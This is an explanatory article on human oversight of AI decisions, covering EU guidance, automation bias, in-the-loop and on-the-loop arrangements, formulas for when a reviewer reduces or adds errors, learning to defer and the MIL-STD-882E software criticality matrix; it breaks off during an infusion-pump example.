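# Human oversight of AI decisions: when overriding works, and how much testing should replace it

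## What human oversight of an AI decision is

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to monitor an AI system and intervene when it makes a mistake or may do harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) gives an example from a hospital. An AI tool analyses a CT scan of a patient's head, highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability that the brain is bleeding. A radiologist examines the same images, sees the tool's probability and signs the diagnosis. If the tool has missed a bleed, the radiologist can override it by writing a different report. An override is a person's decision to replace, block or stop what the AI system decided or was about to do.

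The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes oversight as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. A reviewer can formally do all three and still contribute nothing, so the EDPS adds two stricter terms. Oversight is "meaningful" if the person's involvement improves the quality of the decisions and is more than a formality. It is "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. A radiologist who signs every report unread provides neither kind of oversight, a habit commonly called rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without examining them.

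Human review is also a poor remedy for a badly designed system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) warns that a system has a deficient design if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm, and that nobody should put it into production until the risks are under control. On that view, the reviewer should catch the errors that remain after engineering and testing. Those errors should be rare, which makes the reviewer's work harder because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, people are poorly suited to monitoring passively for long periods.

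### Automation bias

The radiologist in the example sees the tool's score before signing, and the score can sway the reading. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes it to people overlooking the cues that signal an error or believing the machine's judgement to be better than their own. The EDPS adds that people may also decide not to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right.

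Researchers first described the bias in aviation, long before current AI. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when a radiologist passes over a small bleed on a CT scan because the tool highlighted nothing. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as when the tool marks a harmless spot as a bleed and the radiologist orders treatment. The distinction matters because a reviewer who looks only at the cases a system flags can never correct the ones it failed to flag.

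*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the product's credibility, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The product was simulated, so these results measure how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, and are not a forecast for any hospital's own software.

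One way to limit the bias is to hide the model's output from the reviewer. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* assessment reports 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024 to 2025, worth £0.8 billion. A member of staff handles every referred case. According to the DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025), that person receives no risk rating and is not told that the referral came from a model. The department also mixes in cases from a control group. Without them, staff could infer that any case they received had been flagged as suspicious.

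### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The radiologist and the DWP officer both act before a decision takes effect. Other arrangements place the person further from the decision, and their usual names in Europe come from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that the European Commission set up in June 2018. The group's guidelines, presented on 8 April 2019, list human agency and oversight as the first of seven requirements and name three approaches to oversight (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper published the same day, defines the three approaches.

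*Human in the loop* means that a person intervenes in every decision cycle of the system. In the hospital, a radiologist has the chance to change each diagnosis before it reaches the patient's file.

*Human on the loop* means that people can intervene during a system's design and then monitor its operation. In everyday use, the term now means only the monitoring, where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

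*Human in command* is the widest of the three. People oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

The group added to its definition of human in the loop that in many cases such intervention "is neither possible nor desirable". The policy paper gives no reasons, but some systems work too fast for a person to approve each step. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) mentions one example, the automatic control of fuel injector pumps, for which engineers set the permitted limits beforehand. Where a person could keep up, waiting for approval may do more harm than the errors it prevents. The expert group later turned its guidelines into a checklist, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2020), which kept the three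 definitions but dropped the remark. The checklist also let organisations tick more than one approach for the same system, and asked whether the overseers had specific training and whether there was a "stop button" or safe way to abort.

Oversight of a single kind of decision can move from one approach to another. In Utah, Doctronic's AI system handles requests to renew prescriptions. Under the plan that Fortune (2026) reported in January, a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine before the system may process that category independently, and doctors then check 10% of later ones. Oversight would then move from in the loop to on the loop. The state remains in command throughout because the system operates under an agreement with the state. The pilot is still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every prescription, according to the Utah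 Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

Early figures from the pilot show why approval rates are a poor measure of oversight. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that after five months, the system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own reviewing physicians had agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That rate of agreement could come from careful doctors checking a good system or from hurried doctors approving whatever came up. Telling the two apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong and how many of those the doctors stopped. The state's AI office has begun an independent review.

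### The 2019 principle: less oversight, more testing

Under Utah's plan, doctors step back only after a period of full review has shown how the system performs. The expert group's guidelines contain a general rule of this kind: "all other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over an ...". The European Commission repeated the sentence unchanged in its policy paper.

In its earlier draft of December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on AI attached the same consequence to "the greater degree of autonomy that is given to an AI system". Autonomy is what a system does without help, while oversight also depends on the people around it, so a system can have a lot of both or little of both. A warehouse robot that plans its own routes has a lot of autonomy, but a supervisor who can see it clearly and press a stop button can still exercise considerable oversight. Software that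 only recommends a diagnosis has little autonomy, but a doctor with a minute per case and no independent way to check the recommendation can exercise hardly any oversight. If the stakes were the same, the draft would require more testing of the robot, and the final text would require more testing of the diagnostic software.

Another sentence in the draft helps to explain the rule: AI systems must continue to behave as intended "when feedback signals become sparser". A reviewer's corrections are feedback, so an organisation that removes the reviewer loses both a safeguard and one of its ways of finding out that the system has started to fail. Testing before release and monitoring afterwards then have to provide that information.

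The principle holds only "all other things being equal", and the stakes of two AI systems rarely are equal. The European Commission contrasts an application that suggests an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer, and accepts less stringent supervision for the book application. The principle therefore applies when comparing two cancer tools, one under closer human control than the other, but not when comparing a cancer tool with a book application.

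How much oversight a person has depends on whether "can" refers to formal authority or to what happens in practice. A radiologist with the authority to rewrite any report formally has complete oversight, but has little in practice if automation bias leads them to accept most of the tool's mistakes. The EDPS takes the practical view that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. On this reading, the principle applies to many systems that have a human in the loop, and adding a human sign-off does not exempt an organisation from testing.

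Even on this reading, the principle calls for more testing when there is less oversight but doesn't set an amount. If a hospital stops having radiologists check the scans, the principle doesn't specify whether it needs a thousand further test scans or a hundred thousand, or what result the tool must achieve. It also doesn't establish how much the radiologists' checks helped in the first place. That depends on three quantities: the share of the tool's decisions that are wrong before any review (the error rate), the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer notices and overrides (the catch rate), and the share of right decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones (the wrongful override rate). Without these rates, nobody can say how large a gap the extra testing has to fill, even if testing can fill it, which is disputed. The group didn't need to settle these questions because its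 guidelines were non-binding, but the EU's AI Act has since made human oversight of high-risk systems a legal requirement.

### What a reviewer is supposed to achieve

A reviewer's value also depends on the task. Gaube and colleagues, whose framework grew out of a 2025 research seminar with specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three ways oversight can do this, each more demanding than the last.

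The least demanding form of oversight is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the CT tool stops working, the radiologist reads the scan unaided. The person must understand the situation well enough to take control safely, but does not have to find a hidden mistake if the failure is obvious or the system signals it. Many systems do not signal their failures. The EDPS cites a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. A system that does not detect the truck cannot warn the driver about it, so the driver has the harder task of noticing the error.

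Error detection, the middle aim, is that harder task. The system is running normally and its output looks like any other, but the person has to recognise that the output is inadequate and decide whether to override it. According to Gaube and colleagues, success depends on whether the error is detectable at all, whether this particular overseer can identify it, and whether the available intervention works. Even the best radiologist cannot see a bleed that does not show on the image. A radiologist without the training to recognise a visible bleed will miss it, and spotting it does not help if the report has already gone out.

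The most demanding aim, which they call synergy, is for the person and the AI system together to perform better than either would alone. This requires the reviewer to override wrong outputs and leave right ones untouched. A radiologist who corrects ten of the tool's wrong readings but wrongly changes twelve right ones signs two more wrong reports than the tool would have produced by itself. The EDPS lists the belief that people and machines work better together among the flawed assumptions behind many oversight schemes. It explains that without deliberate design and training, the pair may combine the weaknesses of both.

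An organisation should know which of these it is relying on. A hospital that keeps a radiologist available in case the software breaks down has arranged for handover. It should not assume that the same radiologist, with the same time and training, will also notice when the software gives a plausible but wrong reading.

### Single outputs and whole systems

Everything so far concerns a person who deals with one output at a time. The EDPS regards this real-time oversight as the most consequential kind, because the person can still act before the output takes effect. But some faults cannot be seen in a single output. If a tool misses slightly more bleeds in older patients than in younger ones, a radiologist can find the pattern only by comparing thousands of scans.

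Gaube and colleagues therefore add two layers to real-time oversight. In systemic oversight, people such as the system's designers follow its performance over many cases, watch for drift (a gradual change in how well the model performs) and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to demand that the developer retrain the model. Human in the loop belongs to the real-time layer, while human in command belongs largely to the other two, because a decision to restrict or withdraw a system needs evidence about the system as a whole.

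Sources define "oversight" differently. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for what people do before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, and "oversight" for review after the fact and for governance. By their definitions the radiologist's sign-off is control, while the EDPS treats it as the core of oversight. The two concede that the boundary is partly a choice. Quality inspection at the end of an automated production line can count as oversight of the line, or as one component of a larger system that includes the inspectors. Whichever term an organisation uses, Manheim and Homewood want it to state what the supervision is for and how it achieves that purpose.

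The layers depend on one another for information. In the hospital example of Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist overrides a wrong output and changes the report, which protects one patient. Clinical safety officers review summaries of false alarms and missed findings and consider how these affect treatment. A governance committee can then limit the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and inform the vendor. This works better if the radiologist reports the anomaly as well as correcting it, because an unrecorded correction leaves the fault in place, and the next patient's radiologist may miss it.

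## Calculating whether a reviewer reduces errors

A hospital that has a radiologist check every reading its CT tool makes expects the radiologist to correct more readings than they spoil. Whether that happens depends on how often the tool is wrong (e), how often the radiologist catches its errors (d) and how often they override a correct reading (f). The hospital can estimate d and f, for instance by planting errors among the scans, and then calculate the rest.

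### Residual error

Take a yes/no decision, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. The tool gets a share e of these decisions wrong. The reviewer overrides a share d of the wrong ones, and because only two answers are possible, each of those overrides produces the right answer. That leaves e(1 − d) of all decisions wrong. The tool gets the remaining 1 − e right, but the reviewer changes a share f of them to wrong ones, which adds (1 − e)f. The share of decisions still wrong after review is therefore:

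residual error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the tool is wrong on 2% of scans, and the radiologist corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrides 3% of its correct readings. In 10,000 scans, the tool makes 200 errors, of which the radiologist corrects 100. The radiologist also wrongly overrides 294 of the 9,800 correct readings. The hospital ends up with 394 wrong reports (3.94%), compared with 200 from the tool alone, so review nearly doubles the errors. The tool's correct readings outnumber its errors by 49 to 1, so overriding 3% of them adds more errors than the radiologist removes by catching half of the tool's mistakes.

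### The break-even error rate

Review reduces errors only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, that is, if ed is greater than (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives the break-even error rate:

e = f/(d + f)

For this radiologist, the break-even error rate is 0.03/0.53, or 5.7%. The radiologist reduces total errors if the tool's error rate is higher than that and adds errors if it is lower. The table uses the same d and f for 10,000 scans read by tools of different quality.

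| Tool's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 240 | 1,240 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 270 | 770 |
| 5.7% | 566 | 283 | 283 | 566 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 294 | 394 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 297 | 347 |

A hospital could easily miss that the radiologist now adds errors, because its total would still fall after an upgrade. If it replaced the 10% tool with the 2% tool and kept the radiologist, its wrong reports would fall from 770 to 394, but without the radiologist they would fall to 200. However good the tool becomes, the error rate with this radiologist never drops below 3%, because the radiologist wrongly overrides 3% of the tool's correct results.

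If a reviewer ignores the machine, decides every case afresh, and errs on a share h of cases whether or not the machine was right, then d is 1 − h, f is h, and the break-even rate is h. Review then helps only if the person is more accurate than the machine. A reviewer who uses the machine's output well can do better than this.

Experiments broadly fit the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled studies of people working with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combinations in that analysis did 0.46 better than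 the better partner when the human was stronger, and 0.54 worse when the AI was stronger. The experiments cover many kinds of collaboration besides review and their results vary widely, so they support the direction of the effect but don't give values of d or f for any particular workplace.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment that comes close to this calculation. Participants saw the judgements of a model that was 90% accurate, but were only 76% accurate themselves. Their changes raised the number of errors from about 10 in 100 to 24. People are known to be poor at detecting lies, so their overrides were likely to add errors.

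### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all mistakes equally. If they differ in harm, review is worthwhile when e × d × (harm of an AI error) exceeds (1 − e) × f × (harm of a wrongful override). In the example with the 2% tool, the radiologist corrects an AI error in 1% of cases and wrongly overrides the tool in 2.94%, so review is worthwhile if an uncorrected AI error does more than 2.94 times as much harm as a wrongful override. That is plausible if the tool's errors are mostly missed bleeds and the radiologist's are mostly unnecessary second scans. The radiologist could then save lives despite roughly doubling the number of errors. To check whether this is the case, the hospital would need separate rates for missed bleeds and false alarms.

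The formula also assumes that overriding a wrong answer produces the right one. With more than two possible answers, a reviewer can catch a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one. If r is the share of caught errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer, d becomes d × r. If r is 80%, a reviewer who catches 50% of all errors corrects only 40% of all errors, and the break-even rate rises from 5.7% to 7%.

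*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food benefits, separates detecting errors from correcting them. Its AI flags 80% of the detectable errors and its human reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. Cutting either rate to 60% had the same effect, leaving 17 jurisdictions able to reach the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases. Raising either rate to 100% increased the number to 21. Failed corrections still used up the reviewers' time.

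People and machines also tend to find the same cases hard. A radiologist who reads 95% of scans correctly unaided may catch fewer than 95% of the tool's errors, because those errors may be concentrated among the faintest bleeds. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured this with face recognition in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They collected pairs of photographs of different people that commercial algorithms had scored as similar enough to match, and asked 801 untrained volunteers, who did not see the algorithms' decisions, whether each pair showed the same person. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that got through at a lenient security setting and 21% of those that got through at a strict one. So d fell from about 91% to 79% as the algorithms made fewer errors.

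Far fewer false matches would still get past reviewers at the strict setting, because it produces roughly a hundredth as many, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them. But an agency that tested its reviewers at the lenient setting and assumed the same catch rate at the strict one would underestimate the number that get through by more than half. The share of false matches that volunteers accepted also varied nearly twofold across four algorithms of similar accuracy.

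The volunteers also rejected about a third of the true matches. With f at 33% and d at 79%, the break-even error rate is 29%, so review at the strict setting would add errors unless at least 29% of the declared matches were false. Real reviewers would probably do better, because the researchers picked the true pairs that the algorithms scored as least alike. A police force might accept many wrongly rejected matches to avoid one wrongful arrest.

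When errors are rare, d may be even lower. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so checking highly accurate output can become more expensive as accuracy improves. The table above holds d at 50% in every row, so it probably overstates the radiologist's performance in the bottom rows.

### Why strictness raises both rates

If a hospital worried about missed errors told its radiologist to be more suspicious of the tool, d would rise, but so would f. Signal detection theory, a model of decisions made on uncertain evidence, explains why. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) applied the theory to people monitoring automated equipment, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it for the oversight of AI.

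In this model, each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but impressions vary, and some right outputs look worse than some wrong ones. Plotted on a graph, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. The reviewer overrides every output whose suspiciousness exceeds some level, called the criterion. A stricter reviewer sets the criterion lower and so overrides more outputs from both curves. The distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations, measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Its name is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime", a different quantity from the catch rate d):

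d′ = z(d) − z(f)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(3%) is −1.88. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) describes two people who each have a d′ of 2.0. One detects 84% of targets with 16% false alarms, and the other detects 98% with 50% false alarms. If they reviewed the tool that errs on 2% of scans, the first would leave 16% of reports wrong and the second 49%, even though they tell good readings from bad ones equally well.

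The radiologist in the example has a d′ of 1.88. In the next table, d′ and the tool's 2% error rate stay the same, and only the strictness changes.

| Strictness | Catch rate (d) | Wrongful override rate (f) | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 73% | 10% | 10.35% |
| As in the example | 50% | 3% | 3.94% |
| More lenient | 24% | 0.5% | 2.00% |
| Best possible | 13% | 0.13% | 1.87% |

The last row follows from a formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). The reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, β is the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones, 98/2 = 49. If missing an error is worse than a wrongful override, β falls and the reviewer should override more readily. With equal harms, even the best criterion only reduces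 the residual error from 2% to 1.87%, so telling this radiologist to override more or less readily cannot make the review very useful.

To raise d without raising f, the hospital has to move the curves further apart. It could give the radiologist earlier scans and the patient's symptoms, or more time and training. If d′ rose from 1.88 to 3, the radiologist would catch 87% of the tool's errors instead of 50%, with f still at 3%. But 3.2% of reports would still be wrong, mostly because of wrongful overrides. Using the best criterion for the new d′ would cut the error rate to 1.1%, just over half the tool's own rate.

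Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, varied both suspicion and information in an experiment with AI models as the reviewers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors, and could always see the customer review that exposed the error. When recommendations came with a longer account of the checks supposedly behind them, the share of correct recommendations that one model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The five models together caught at least 99% of the errors throughout, so the extra suspicion caught almost no additional errors. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described sharply reduced wrongful rejections. The experiment doesn't establish that people react the same way, but it does show that an accuracy test limited to planted errors could give a perfect score to a reviewer that rejects most correct recommendations.

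### Choosing which cases a person sees

A reviewer who increases errors overall may still reduce them in some types of case. Suppose 110 of the tool's 200 errors are among 1,000 blurred scans and the other 90 are among 9,000 clear ones. The blurred scans have an error rate of 11%, above the radiologist's break-even rate of 5.7%. If the radiologist checks only the blurred scans, they leave 55 of the errors uncorrected and add about 27 new ones. Including the 90 errors in the clear scans, the total is 172 wrong reports, compared with 200 without review and 394 with review of every scan.

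The general rule compares what review gains and loses on a single case. Let p be the probability that the AI is wrong on that case. Review prevents an AI error with probability p × d and introduces a mistake with probability (1 − p) × f, and it also takes the reviewer's time. A person should therefore see the case when:

p × d × (harm of an AI error) > (1 − p) × f × (harm of a wrongful override) + cost of review

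Suppose d is 0.6, f is 0.03, either mistake does harm worth 1,000, and a review costs 20. For a case with p = 10%, the expected benefit is 60 and the expected loss is 27 + 20 = 47, so review is worthwhile. For a case with p = 5%, the benefit is 30 and the loss is 28.5 + 20 = 48.5, so it is not. Review becomes worthwhile when p is above 7.9%. If review were free, the threshold would be f/(d + f), or 4.8%, which is the earlier break-even rate applied to single cases. The rates d and f may differ between easy and hard cases, and an organisation that knows the rates for each type should use them.

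The calculation should also include the time a reviewer spends checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error grows with time, but more and more slowly. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it adds 600 minutes of work later, checking saves time only when more than 0.85% of outputs are wrong. The model leaves out wrongful overrides, which would raise that threshold. Above the threshold, a better AI saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. A worker who stops checking when going on would no longer save time on average will check less as the AI improves, so 0.85% of outputs will still contain errors that get through.

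*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models reviewers with queues, and counts the delay to later cases against sending a case to an expert. The threshold for review therefore depends on the backlog, and a case worth reviewing when the queue is short may not be worth reviewing when it is long. The experts in the model are always right (d = 1 and f = 0 in the notation used here). With fallible experts, fewer cases would be worth sending.

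### Learning to defer

The rule requires an estimate of p for each case. In research on learning to defer, researchers train a system to choose which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. Madras and colleagues wanted to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and models. Mozannar and Sontag treated the predictor and the "rejector", the component that decides who answers, as a single problem.

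When a model defers a case, a person decides it instead of checking the model's answer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains that if all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to hand over a case when the person is more likely to be right than the model. If the model is 90% sure of its reading and radiologists are right on 93% of similar scans, the radiologist should decide. If they are right on only 85%, the model should keep the case, even though the scan is difficult for it. A system that hands over every case it is unsure about, without considering the person's accuracy, will sometimes send cases to someone who does worse.

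The rejector therefore has to learn about the people as well as the model. The analysis in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that the training examples include the experts' own decisions and that conditions stay the same after deployment. A hospital that hires new radiologists or doubles their workload breaks the second assumption.

People are also valuable partly because they have information the rejector lacks. Two patients may have identical scans, but the radiologist knows that one of them fell down the stairs that morning. The rejector receives only the scans, so it has to treat both patients alike. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that in such cases the rejector can do no better than use the person's average accuracy over all patients with the same scans. This partly wastes the person's extra knowledge, which is often the reason for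 keeping a human involved.

### When the system's confidence is wrong

Both the routing rule and learning to defer depend on calibrated confidence scores. A model is calibrated if, among cases on which it reports 95% confidence, it is right 95% of the time. With the costs from the routing example, an overconfident model that reports a 5% chance of error when the true chance is 10% keeps a case that a person should have reviewed, at an expected loss of 13. An underconfident model that reports 10% when the true chance is 5% sends a case to review unnecessarily, at an expected loss of 18.5.

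A model can be calibrated on average and still fail to send reviewers the cases they should see. Suppose it reports a 3% chance of error on every scan. The true error rate is 2% for the 90% of patients with common conditions and 12% for the 10% with rare ones, which averages 3%. Because 3% is below the dividing line of 7.9%, no scan goes to a reviewer, although every scan of a patient with a rare condition should. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites medical research in which uneven calibration made a model's abstentions harmful for under-represented conditions, even though its overall calibration error looked small. It also cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model at all. A hospital therefore can't assume that its doctors will handle deferred cases as well as ordinary ones.

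The share of cases that need a person can also differ greatly between systems of nearly equal accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. Someone choosing between them on accuracy alone would have missed a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

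People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used an AI's reported confidence to predict whether its answer was right, and they improved with practice even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. This helps only with cases a person sees. If an overconfident system decides a case without referring it to a reviewer, nobody checks the answer, and the mistake is never recorded as evidence of the overconfidence.

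Saketos and colleagues designed their method to address this problem. For each confidence level, their algorithm assumes the lowest model accuracy still compatible with the expert reviews completed so far. At the start there are no reviews, so it assumes the worst and favours sending cases to experts. It leaves more cases to the model only as the reviews show that the model's answers at that confidence level can be trusted.

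## Setting the degree of oversight by stakes and control

Before writing a rule that routes cases to a reviewer, the designer has to decide what kind of oversight the whole system gets. A person can approve each decision (human in the loop), monitor the system with the power to intervene (human on the loop), or audit it periodically. An audit does not stop individual errors, but it can lead to corrections, compensation or withdrawal of the system.

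Regulators usually say that oversight should match the risk. The EDPS (2026) calls for "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe" processes where a system puts people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter ones elsewhere. This helps a designer decide how much effort to put into oversight, but not what form it should take. Systems that rank transplant patients and systems that trade shares can both do great harm. A committee can spend an afternoon reviewing a transplant list, but nobody can approve each trade when a computer places it within milliseconds.

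### The deciding factors

Severity is the harm from the worst error that could credibly happen. A drug pump that is usually off by only a drop may still be able to deliver a fatal dose. High severity justifies having a person approve every decision, but it doesn't make that person better at spotting errors.

Finding an error late helps only if the action can be reversed. A council that wrongly refuses a parking permit can issue it a month later, so an audit may be enough. A surgeon cannot undo an amputation, so a later audit would not help the patient. Designers can sometimes make an action reversible. A bank can hold large transfers for a day, and software can move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, so a person who notices the mistake a few hours later can still prevent the harm.

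Monitoring works only if the person can notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. Requiring approval removes that time limit because the system doesn't act until the person agrees, but the delay can also do harm. In a medical emergency, for example, review may slow an urgent decision (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). If a system is too fast for monitoring and cannot wait for approval, engineers have to build in limits beforehand, as they do for fuel injector pumps.

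Human approval can fail when there are too many decisions to check properly, even if each one could wait. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking them all would take 333 hours, or 48 reviewers working seven hours each. Five reviewers would have only 12.6 seconds per decision, though the agency could still describe the process as having a human in the loop.

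Finally, someone has to be able to see the error. Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and note that auditing old logs helps only if the auditor can work out what happened. A missed bleed on a CT scan may become obvious when the patient returns, so an audit can find errors that the radiologist could not see on the day. But a lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so neither a reviewer nor an auditor can recognise a wrong refusal from the file. The lender would have to test the system another way, for example by granting some of the loans it would have refused.

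| Arrangement | Works best when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | Errors are severe or irreversible, decisions can wait, and reviewers have time for each one | Reviewers have seconds per case, or the output gives no sign of the error |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | There are many decisions, failures are visible, and harm develops slowly | Harm occurs before a person can react |
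| Periodic audit | Errors are mild and reversible, and later events reveal them | Nobody can undo the harm, or the truth never comes out |

If a system falls into the right-hand column in every row, its errors are severe, irreversible and too fast to stop. The organisation then has to rely on engineered limits and testing, or not use the system.

Scales that match oversight to risk alone can overlook whether a person is able to act in time. Kandikatla and Radeljić assign human on the loop to low-risk systems and human in the loop to medium- and high-risk ones, and reserve human in command for sensitive or critical situations. On this scale, a high-risk system that acts in milliseconds would get a reviewer who cannot keep up. Their example of human in command, a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial, is human in the loop under the European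 expert group's definitions.

### MIL-STD-882E: the less human control, the more analysis

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's safety standard for military systems, contains the fullest rule linking human control to the rigour of analysis and testing. Under the standard, engineers assess hardware risks by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. They can rarely estimate how often a piece of software will fail, and they have no historical data for new software, so for software they combine severity with the degree of control that the software has.

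Severity has four categories. A Catastrophic accident could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. A Critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents make someone miss at least a day of work, and Negligible ones cause lesser injuries or losses below $100,000.

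The degree of control has five categories. The numbers in the table are the software criticality index, which determines the work required. An index of 1 requires the most work.

| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no possibility of safe detection and intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
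| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
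| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has a minimum set of required tasks. If the developer skips them, the programme manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal assessment so that someone can accept the risk at the level shown.

| Index | Required work | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
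| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software has no safety role | None |

The standard dates from May 2012. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon presentation, that the Defense Department issued Change 1 in September 2023 and that a working group had since found 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force was to write a successor, MIL-STD-882F, only if the group recommended it and a senior council approved. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists Change 1 as the latest version. On 1 May, the Department of the Air Force (2026)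 issued a safety rule for its Arnold engineering test complex. The rule still builds on Change 1 and uses the same matrix, with letters instead of category numbers.

### One infusion pump, acting and advising

Take AI software that regulates a sedative through an infusion pump in a military hospital. An overdose could kill, so the severity is Catastrophic.

In the first version, the software changes the dose by itself. If nobody could detect and stop an overdose in time, the software is Autonomous and its index is 1. The developer must analyse everything from the requirements to the code and test in depth. If the hospital adds an independent device that stops the pump when the patient's breathing slows, and the device has time to work, the software becomes Semi-autonomous, but its index is still 1.

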